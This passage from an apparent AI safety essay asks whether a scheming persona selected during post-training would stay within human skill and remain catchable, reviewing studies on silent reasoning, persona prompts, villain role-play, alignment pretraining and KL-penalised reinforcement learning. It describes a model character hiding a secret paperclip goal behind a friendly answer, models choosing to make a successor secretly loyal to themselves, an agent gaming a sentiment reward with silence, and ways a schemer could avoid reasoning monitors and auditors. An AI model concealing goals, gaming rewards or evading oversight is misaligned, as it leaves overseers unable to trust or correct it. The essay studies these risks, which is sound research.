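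Other experiments show how easily models fail to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, made-up facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When the models had to say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, although they could recall each fact separately. They did well when they could write out the steps, and could also succeed without doing so if both facts had appeared in the same document or if one was a real fact from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from either result, because a model may have seen the answer to a real-world question before, while made-up facts may be unusually hard to use.

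Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found why small models trained on symbols can fail to combine two facts. A model processes its input in successive layers. The lower layers correctly identified the name linking the two facts, but the upper layers had mostly learned to output a name they received, and could not use it to look up another fact. The models managed the second step only if that fact had already served as a second step in training. Running the same layers twice greatly improved the results. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, also tested looped models of this kind. Two of their three designs answered almost every question when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict all the text, as real language models are, accuracy rose and then fell again.

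Making a model larger doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a puzzle of seven short sentences given to models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words or parts of words. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three described someone as born in the same year as one of those people, and the last was a question about someone's birth year. The best models scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the training data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

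Leading commercial models do better, though unevenly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions that a model could answer from words appearing together. The best models connected facts silently, without writing out the steps, 80 per cent of the time when the link was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow five or six steps silently in a benchmark of such chains. The failures of small models are therefore a poor guide to what a current model can do. A character that has trouble connecting two facts silently can usually write out the steps instead, although anyone monitoring its reasoning might then read them.

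### What a fraud would take

Suppose a clerk plans to pay his employer's money to a supplier that doesn't exist. He needs to know enough accounting to make the invoices look ordinary, and enough law to set up a company that nobody will connect with him. He also needs to understand computers well enough to know what the payment system records, and people well enough to answer a suspicious manager. Specialists teach all four subjects to students, but few people have studied them all. A clerk who hasn't must either guess or find an accomplice, who may make mistakes, demand a larger share or go to the police.

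A character with pooled knowledge would need neither an accomplice nor skill generalisation. Selection alone could give it the competence of a good specialist in each subject, and both theory and experiment offer reasonable support for that mechanism. The character could stay within the human range in each subject, such as accounting or law. The competence claim would then hold for each subject separately but not for the character as a whole, because no human clerk has specialist skill in all four subjects.

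The theorem about selection requires the people who know a subject best to write the most about it. This may not hold for fraud, because successful fraudsters have every reason not to write about how they got away with it. Much of the writing on fraud comes from people who were caught, from investigators and journalists, and from novelists who have never committed it. A model that pools this text might learn a good deal about how frauds fail and little about how undetected ones succeed. Auditors and investigators narrow this gap by publishing detailed accounts of what they check, which also reveal something about what they miss.

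Much practical skill is never written down. An experienced swindler may sense when a victim is about to become suspicious without being able to explain how. Cunningham holds that most human knowledge is tacit in this way, but argues that a model can still learn some of it. People reveal tacit knowledge in the judgements they make, so a model that learns to predict those judgements must contain some of the knowledge behind them. If thousands of auditors' reports record which accounts looked wrong, a model might learn what makes an account look wrong even though no auditor ever stated a rule. This requires a written record of the judgements, which is likely for audits and much less likely for a swindler's private conversations. Pooling experts' skills should therefore help a villain more with documents than with handling people face to face.

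Misconceptions about crime could also survive pooling. If most stories treat a deleted file as gone for good, a character drawn from fiction may delete a file and leave evidence that any forensic specialist could recover from the disk. Krestnikov's results suggest that training may not correct such a mistake if it is consistent enough. But forensic specialists write about deleted files too, and a character written as a competent professional is more likely to draw on their text than on thrillers.

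A more serious objection is that a model that portrays people as faithfully as Dearnaley expects should portray their ignorance too, so a realistic crooked accountant wouldn't know much about computer logs. This may well be true of an accountant in a story, but the assistants people use every day already combine one steady character with far more knowledge than any person has. Abreu and colleagues point out that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Its character stays the same when the subject changes, and users don't find it incoherent even though no human could know so much. Developers reward good answers in every field, so a villain selected by mistake would probably know as much as the honest assistant.

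The comparison with assistants shows that a character can answer questions from many fields when asked. Fraud requires more, because the clerk has to notice without prompting that his invoices raise a question of tax law, then see how the answer changes his plans for the company and the payment system. The experiments on two-hop questions are relevant, but they test whether a model can connect two facts when the question already specifies the connection.

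A villain with wide knowledge could therefore still be a mediocre planner. In the chess experiment, pooling the play of players rated 1000 produced a model rated about 1500, mainly by removing blunders, but that model still had a less than even chance of beating Stockfish's lowest setting. A schemer who rarely blunders would be harder to catch than most, but a long fraud also requires taking steps in the right order and changing plans when something unexpected happens. Picking the most common next step may avoid obvious errors without producing a good plan, because the best plan may begin with a step that few people would take. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, which a schemer would need in order to invent a fraud that investigators had never seen.

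## What if the character is written as cleverer than any human?

Fiction describes people who invent frauds that no investigator has seen before, detectives who solve crimes at a glance, and machines that outwit all of humanity. A language model learns these characters from the same body of text as it learns clerks and accountants, so post-training could in principle select one of them. That character's skill would depend on what a model can learn from a story about a feat that nobody has performed.

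### Feats without methods

Suppose a novelist writes that a mastermind glanced at an enemy cipher and read it in seconds. She didn't have to break a cipher to write this, because she made up the message herself and perhaps typed some gibberish for the coded version. A model that learns to predict this page learns that masterminds read ciphers in seconds and amaze onlookers, but not how to read a cipher, because the page contains no method. A worked solution to 347 × 28, by contrast, shows the method line by line.

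Some fiction explains how a character does something clever. Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold-Bug" prints a coded message and explains how the hero solves it by counting how often each symbol occurs. A model could learn some real codebreaking from this, but only because Poe knew how to do it. If no author has a skill, a story can say that a character has it but can't show how it's done.

Authors can also make a character look clever by controlling the world around him. A crime writer decides who the murderer is and then plants the clues, so the detective's boldest guesses turn out right. A villain who guessed as boldly outside a novel would often be wrong, because nobody would have arranged the evidence for him.

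In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley writes that whenever a film introduces someone as a genius, the viewer immediately knows which mistakes the character will make, unless those mistakes would damage the plot. He thinks this happens because people of roughly average intelligence are very bad at working out what a much cleverer person would do. Most viewers enjoy the films anyway, so writers have little reason to do better. This is his impression rather than a count of films, but it suggests that a model faithfully imitating such a character would talk like a genius and still make the mistakes the screenwriter failed to notice, unless the story needed it to avoid them.

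A screenwriter doesn't become any cleverer by calling a character a genius, but a model may have abilities that it doesn't use for ordinary characters, and the label could lead it to use them. For example, naming Stockfish in a chess prompt could lead it to play stronger moves.

In training text, the label "Stockfish" appears with real games, whereas "superintelligence" appears mostly in stories and speculation. But the text also puts words such as "expert" and "brilliant" next to real proofs and programs, so a model might have learned that higher praise goes with better work. A character described as a superintelligence would then be as capable as the model could make it, regardless of how capable the writers who invented such characters were. The label couldn't add ability the model lacked, so it could at most close the gap between the model's usual performance and its best.

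### Do labels change measured skill?

Researchers can measure this gap with persona prompts, which tell a model who it is before asking it a question. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) describes conflicting early results. Some researchers reported better reasoning from expert personas in 2023 and 2024, while others found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

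In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks whose answers a program could check. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of label. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37 per cent of tasks when the label named a fairly narrow field, such as ancient history. When the label was even narrower, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22 per cent of tasks and improved on half as many.

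Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more than telling the model it was an expert. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour lowered its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. If "Your favorite color is green" can affect how well a model answers, a small improvement after "You are an expert" may have little to do with expertise.

The experiment also included labels for low skill. The researchers told models that they were uneducated, or that they had a primary, middle school, high school, college or graduate education. They then checked whether accuracy rose with education, using a measure called Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, it is

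τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If accuracy rises at every level, τ is 1. If one pair is in the wrong order, τ is (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. A value near zero means no consistent relationship between education and accuracy. More education sometimes went with better answers, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the effect inconsistent or negligible on many tasks.

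This result is some evidence against the idea that a model portrays an average person with uncanny accuracy. Someone who left school at eleven would fail most university physics questions, so a model portraying that person faithfully should fail them too. But these models often kept their knowledge whatever schooling the prompt gave them. They might portray ignorance better in a novel, since a story doesn't call for correct answers as an exam question does. Even then, a villain described in the prompt as an ordinary clerk could still know far more than a clerk does.

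In the newer experiments by Hu and colleagues, expert personas lowered factual accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. One question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the small model Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one gives less than 3. Given a mathematics expert persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes below 3. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into a mode suited to following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

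Expert personas did better where presentation mattered. When another language model marked answers out of 10, the personas raised the score for science and technology questions by 0.60. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a more structured layout, not new knowledge. They also tested models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona improved these models' reasoning and coding, even when it was unrelated to the subject.

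The newest test used open-ended tasks and more recent models. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which users gave a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and then a task. They then made a copy of each conversation without the role. A language model marked the answers against a checklist, and a program checked whether they obeyed explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

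| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Obeying explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

The gains in depth are large for some models, but the language model that graded the answers didn't look anything up, so it may have rewarded them for sounding expert. In one example, the cardiologist's guideline for treating heart failure had more specialist detail than the plain version, but it also had a made-up reference. Such fabrications increased only slightly overall, and not in every model. A swindler who made up references might impress a busy manager, but an auditor who looked them up would catch him.

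The label "superintelligent" has been tested only roughly. In a project that took about four days, a participant in an AI safety training course told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that it was cleverer than any human. In 30 text adventures that offer points for lying and stealing, Claude behaved slightly worse with the label than without it, but the difference could easily have been chance, since each version played each game only once. With the label, Claude also refused more of a set of 400 harmful requests. In one case, Claude without the label reasoned that it couldn't write working malware anyway, so agreeing to try would do no harm. With the label, it refused the same request without mentioning its supposed abilities. The project measured conduct, not skill, and the games were too simple to reveal superhuman skill.

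These experiments give little evidence that a grand label brings out much hidden ability. One likely reason is that all the models had been post-trained. Their developers had already rewarded the best answers they could get, so the word "expert" had less to add. A base model could gain more from the label, because it might otherwise write like an average writer. If post-training selects a villain by mistake, the villain's ability therefore depends more on the model than on how the character is described. A character whom the prompt calls a genius will probably be about as capable as the same model's ordinary assistant.

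### Can models play a convincing villain?

A villain also has to deceive, and exam questions don't test that. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models portray fictional characters at four moral levels. Level 1 contains heroes such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, and level 2 contains good people with flaws. Characters at level 3 put their own interests first, and the villains at level 4 set out to harm others. The test set has 200 characters at each level. Each prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes a character and a scene, and asks it to continue the scene.

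Language models then marked the results by listing every departure from the character's personality and rating each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. For example, a character with two lapses of 4 points each over twelve turns would score 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.4.

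The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.13 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.61 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed but good characters and the selfish ones. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of the suspicious king Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match in which she called him an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. The Chinese model GLM-4.6, which ranked first of 17 systems at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations.

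Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate and may make dishonest characters hard to play. Their best evidence is that skill at playing villains doesn't follow general ability. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a popular chatbot ranking but fifteenth as a villain, while GLM-4.6 played villains better despite being only tenth in the general ranking. The average score for villains also didn't improve when models reasoned before answering, going from 2.59 to 2.57. If the models had just not thought hard enough about their schemes, reasoning should have raised that score.

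Other results fit this explanation less well. The two lowest villain scores belong to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not to the Claude models that Yi and colleagues single out for strong safety training. The penalties for particular traits also don't closely match how dishonest those traits are. Among villains, the average penalty was higher for loyal characters (3.74) than for manipulative ones (3.39), although no safety training discourages loyalty. Villains make up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the collection of stories behind the test, and if they are as rare in training text, models have had fewer examples to learn from. Subtle manipulation may also be harder to write than courage, for both models and novelists.

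Testing each model before and after its safety training would help to separate these explanations, but the ranking covers only finished assistants. The answer matters for the competence claim. If safety training causes the clumsiness, it comes from an honest assistant pretending to be wicked, and an assistant that had actually become wicked might not share it. If the models lack skill at deceit, a real villain persona would be clumsy too, at least until models improved.

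The scores also measure how faithfully a model portrays a character, not whether it deceives anyone. In the original novel, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan and he turns her away. A model could earn a perfect score for that scene by writing a manipulation that fails.

### Goals and plots from stories about AI

Fiction may teach a model little about how to perform a superhuman feat, but it contains many descriptions of what a clever machine would want. The paperclip villain from the first section shows how much of a character a model can take from stories. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. The character named paperclips as its secret goal and planned to keep the conversation on the user's needs. It then gave a friendly visible answer that didn't mention paperclips.

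Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would reward a wish to make paperclips. They think that, because the Assistant is an AI, the model gives it the kind of secret that AIs have in stories. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible. In Claude's case, the stories supplied a goal, a reason to hide it and a cover that required no more skill than changing the subject.

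In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested how much such text affects behaviour by training language models from scratch on different collections of text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on about 550 billion words or parts of words. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For two more, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well.

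The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

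| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The effect of bad examples was small and didn't carry over. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time, so 51 per cent doesn't show a settled preference for bad behaviour. The rate fell from 45 to 31 per cent when the researchers removed ordinary text about AI, which is better evidence that such text makes a model expect AI to behave badly. But they removed research papers and news along with the fiction, so the result doesn't show how much of the expectation comes from stories.

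A further test suggests that stories may influence models less than plainer descriptions do. The researchers rewrote out-of-copyright fiction to add admirable AI characters, including a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. Training on these stories was much less effective than training on the artificial documents. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because much of a story's text is scenery and plot, and because the documents were much closer to the test scenarios. If the same holds for villains, an essay on how an AI might deceive its makers could affect a model more than a novel about a murderous computer.

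Post-training reduced some of these differences but didn't remove them. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly in 34 per cent of the article scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model given extra examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model given extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour clearly enough for post-training to discourage it.

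Tice and colleagues note that they measured which actions the models tend to choose, not how well they could carry them out. A model can pick "make the successor loyal to me while appearing honest" without knowing how to fool an inspector. So text about AI can change which character the Assistant resembles, but the character's skill comes from everything else the model has learned.

### Villains who have to lose

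Fictional villains usually lose, often by giving themselves away. They explain their plans to a captured hero, or trust an accomplice who betrays them, because the author needs the truth to come out before the book ends. If a model learned this pattern along with the villains, its own villain might also leave a trail or confess at a dramatic moment. Literary convention, as well as the work of detectives, would then support the claim that such a character can be caught.

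The paperclip episode looks like an example, since the character wrote down its secret where the researchers could read it, though they had already supplied the words "secret goal" and the model had little to do except name one. A stage villain reveals his plans in an aside because the audience needs to know them, and the other characters can't hear. The written reasoning in that episode works in much the same way, so it exposes the character only if somebody reads it.

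A model also adjusts its predictions to the kind of document it is continuing. A confession is likely near the end of a thriller, but not in a company's payment records. A villain handling the company's accounts would therefore be more likely to resemble the fraudsters in court reports than the ones in films. The fraudsters in court reports were also caught, but usually by an audit or an informer, and seldom because they gave themselves away in a speech.

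Even a villain who followed the plot exactly would not be very reassuring. In most stories he fools everyone for a long time and does a great deal of damage before he is caught. The convention that villains are caught by the end doesn't guarantee that people will catch a schemer before the harm is irreversible, which the detectability claim requires.

Some stories already feature more careful villains. Tice and colleagues based the scenario about designing a successor on a passage from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, where an AI called Agent-4 continues its secret plans "more cautiously this time" to avoid proving its critics right. Its writers could give it this habit without knowing how to build a superintelligence. A model can learn to keep quiet from a story, but it can't learn to break a cipher in seconds that way.

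## Does reinforcement learning keep a character within human skill?

A character can also gain skill through practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write down how to do the task, so human skill sets no obvious limit. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random numbers, with no human games to copy, have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go this way. But a language model starts from a base model, and developers often use the KL penalty to keep it close to that base model. If the penalty keeps the model close to human writing, it might also keep a villain close to human skill.

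### The price of unlikely behaviour

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to an output x, π(x) the probability after reinforcement learning, and r(x) the reward for that output. Training with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ p₀), where KL(π ‖ p₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p₀(x))

E is the average over the trained model's outputs. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the base model makes unlikely. Developers choose β, which is the price of each unit of divergence. The best possible solution is

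π\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To show that π\* is optimal, we can rearrange the solution to get r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z and substitute this into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

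This looks like conditioning because exp(r(x)/β) multiplies the prior, as the chance of the rewarded answer did in the example of the honest and malicious programmers. If a passing answer earns 1, a failing answer earns 0 and β is very small, the failing answers almost disappear while the passing ones keep their relative proportions, which gives the base model conditioned on passing the test. On this view, reinforcement learning only selects from what the base model could already have written, which seems to support the competence claim.

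But reinforcement learning can select a very unlikely behaviour while diverging little from the base model. Suppose the base model shows a behaviour once in 2²⁰ outputs, or about once in a million. Making that behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of log₂(2²⁰) = 20 bits, or about 13.9 nats (using natural logarithms). If the output is 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, the average is 0.02 bits per token. A developer who looked only at that average would think the model had barely changed, although it now always does something that almost no human would do.

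The effect of β is also abrupt. If the rare behaviour earns a reward 1 higher than any alternative, a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but its probability is still only 2 per cent. A β of 0.05 multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and its probability is 99.8 per cent.

Small improvements can add up to great skill in the same way. Imagine a fraud that requires fifty decisions, with the base model choosing the best option one time in a hundred at each. It would get all fifty right once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and presumably no human fraudster would. Making the whole sequence certain takes 332 bits, but over 100,000 tokens that is only 0.003 bits per token. A penalty of this kind therefore doesn't rule out skill beyond the human level. However, the formula describes only the best solution, not whether training would find it.

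### Close to the model but far from the people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of the penalty. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model, which is only an imitation of people. Suppose a careful clerk never shares his password. A model trained on his behaviour gives a 1 per cent chance that he will, because it has too little data to rule it out. The model is still a good imitation, since the KL divergence of the clerk from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that shares the password 1 per cent of the time matches the model exactly and incurs no penalty. Yet the agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite, because it sometimes does what he never does. Pretraining pushes a model to assign probability to whatever people do, but is much less effective at making it rule out what they would never do.

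Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealised imitator. It considers every computer program that might have produced the human behaviour it has seen, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates those weights by Bayes' rule. Their Theorem 1 concerns a situation of a kind that has never occurred before. An agent can then earn almost the maximum reward at a total KL cost, relative to the imitator, of roughly

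*d* + K(U) + K(E) + K(*v*ξ) bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes or describes something. U is the function the agent maximises, E is the new event, and *d* is a small constant. In the last term, *v* is the score the agent aims for and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The term is included because a program searching for a good enough plan needs their product as an input.

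The proof starts with any program that predicts people well and constructs a twin that makes exactly the same predictions until E happens, then acts to maximise the reward. The twin needs only a little extra code to recognise E and search for a plan. Because E has never happened, past behaviour cannot favour the original program over the twin. If the extra code is 20 bits long, the imitator gives the twin about a millionth of the original program's weight, and an agent can adopt the twin's behaviour with a penalty of about 20 bits. The agent incurs this penalty once, when it switches, and the unusual behaviour adds almost nothing to it afterwards.

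More training data hardly helps. As the imitator sees more, the simplest event it hasn't seen becomes more complicated, which raises K(E). But Cohen and colleagues prove that K(E) rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The researchers also tested a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open model released in December 2023, wrote the student's replies. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The agent also started from Mixtral, and the researchers built it so that it couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation. They had first tried the usual per-token penalty, but it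 didn't restrain the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line breaks, which left room for more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent produced silence less reliably, but it still used most of its budget to do so. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

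With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent probably moved further from human teachers than its budget suggests. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total budget did not make the silences less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

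The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty doesn't keep behaviour human, but the behaviour wasn't clever. The judge found the original Mixtral more complex than the 20-nat agent in 96 per cent of comparisons. The theorem does cover highly skilled behaviour, since an agent that earns almost the maximum reward may have to outwit everyone who might stop it. But it counts only a program's length, not its running time. A program that searches every possible plan is short, yet it could run for longer than the age of the universe, and no real model can contain the result. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the idealised imitator is unrealistic and that their experiment supports parts of the argument without directly confirming the theorem. In particular, silence was simple for reasons other than earning a high reward.

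### New skills or better use of old ones

If a penalty doesn't enforce the cap, the training process itself might. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or mostly elicits ones it already has. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

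pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), but the base model does just as well given many attempts, training has made the model more reliable without extending what it can do.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises the best-known evidence for elicitation, published by Yue and colleagues in 2025. With hundreds of attempts per problem, their base models solved more problems than the same models did after reinforcement learning. On two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, only the trained model could solve at most 1 per cent of the problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in one training run of Qwen3-14B. The share of problems the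 model solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the share it solved in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The trained model gave its most common answers more often and tried fewer different ones.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when the researchers let it try each one 64 times. But a much longer training run produced what the researchers consider a modest, genuine gain in reasoning. Much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format, and training then appeared to have stopped helping. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent.

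Yang compared 20 models with the versions they had before reinforcement learning. All of them write out long reasoning before they answer, so a model can fail a problem just by running out of space. Yang therefore divided each change in score into the parts due to finishing more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the earlier version could not. A problem counted towards this third part, called reach, only if the earlier version had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Yang also subtracted the problems that the earlier version could solve and the later one could not.

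When the token limit was tight, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change. On problems where the trained models did better with only about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68 per cent and the earlier versions scored 44 per cent. With about 64,000 tokens, the earlier versions scored 80 per cent on the same problems. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five held up when he sampled more answers or read the solutions.

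This is careful evidence about small and medium-sized models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) solving exam problems. All 20 models had trained mainly on mathematics, so the physics results show how well that training transferred, not what they might have learned from practising physics.

Studies of other kinds of training find that models learn more. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that improved over three rounds of reinforcement learning. The better of its two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the base model, GLM 4.5 Air. However, Yue's base models needed many more than 16 attempts to overtake the trained ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

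The usual method has trouble teaching new skills partly because it compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this, in which a stronger teacher guides the model on a few problems just beyond its ability. Some of the model's attempts then succeed, and ordinary reinforcement learning can build on those. This improved pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone. But the first successes depended on the teacher, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found them by itself.

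A model can sometimes learn a new skill without a teacher. Suppose a task takes twenty decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task on average once in 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts, so a developer who rewards only complete successes will probably never see one. If the developer rewards each correct decision, the model can learn all twenty quickly, because it already gets each one right half the time. The trained model then has a skill that almost no sample from the base model would have shown.

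The answer therefore depends on what counts as "new". According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training expands a model's abilities only if the trained model solves some problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability and would eventually write any answer if it had unlimited attempts. In practice, researchers stop much sooner. A behaviour with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ per attempt has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, so researchers would almost certainly count it as absent even in the largest of these tests.

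A villain who can reliably do something harmful is dangerous whether training taught the skill or raised its probability from one in a million to near certainty. Showing that training merely elicits skills the base model already had would support the competence claim only if the base model's rarest successes also stayed within human skill, and pass@*k* doesn't test that.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough consensus that falls between the two views. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may bring out new behaviour near the edge of its ability. The survey also reports that distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's answers, clearly expands what the model can solve.

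Marks and colleagues consider the question poorly understood and cite one 2025 study on each side. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues trained small models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to learn the skill from scratch. The tasks are very different, so the results don't really conflict. They suggest that how much a model can learn from further training depends on the skill, but neither study tests deception.

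### Can a character have skills that no human has?

People who agree that models will become far more capable disagree about whether those models will still resemble characters. Critics of the persona selection model accept a premise of the competence claim, that personas stay close to the pretraining text and so can't be highly capable. They conclude that a highly capable system won't be a persona. Users once had to phrase their questions in peculiar ways to get good answers, and they now need to do this much less. The critics take this as a sign that reinforcement learning is moving models away from the pretraining text. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also describes persona theory as incomplete, even for current systems.

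Defenders of the persona view reply that assistants already have skills that no character in the pretraining text had. For example, post-training teaches them the format for sending commands to a particular company's software tools. On their account, the model just treats the Assistant as a character who knows the format, and the Assistant's other behaviour is still recognisably that of a persona. The defenders see no sign so far that more capable assistants are less like characters. One of them also takes the change in prompting as support for the persona view, since a person can usually understand a question however it is phrased.

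The example shows that a character can have some knowledge no human has, but a command format is a very small skill, so the example doesn't show that the character would survive a huge increase in ability. Either side's view still weakens the reassuring argument that characters learned from human text are limited to human skill and can be caught. If the critics are right, a highly capable system isn't a persona, so the human origin of personas doesn't limit it. If the defenders are right, a villain could keep an ordinary motive such as resentment while training made it better than any person at acting on that motive.

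### Persuasion against human experts

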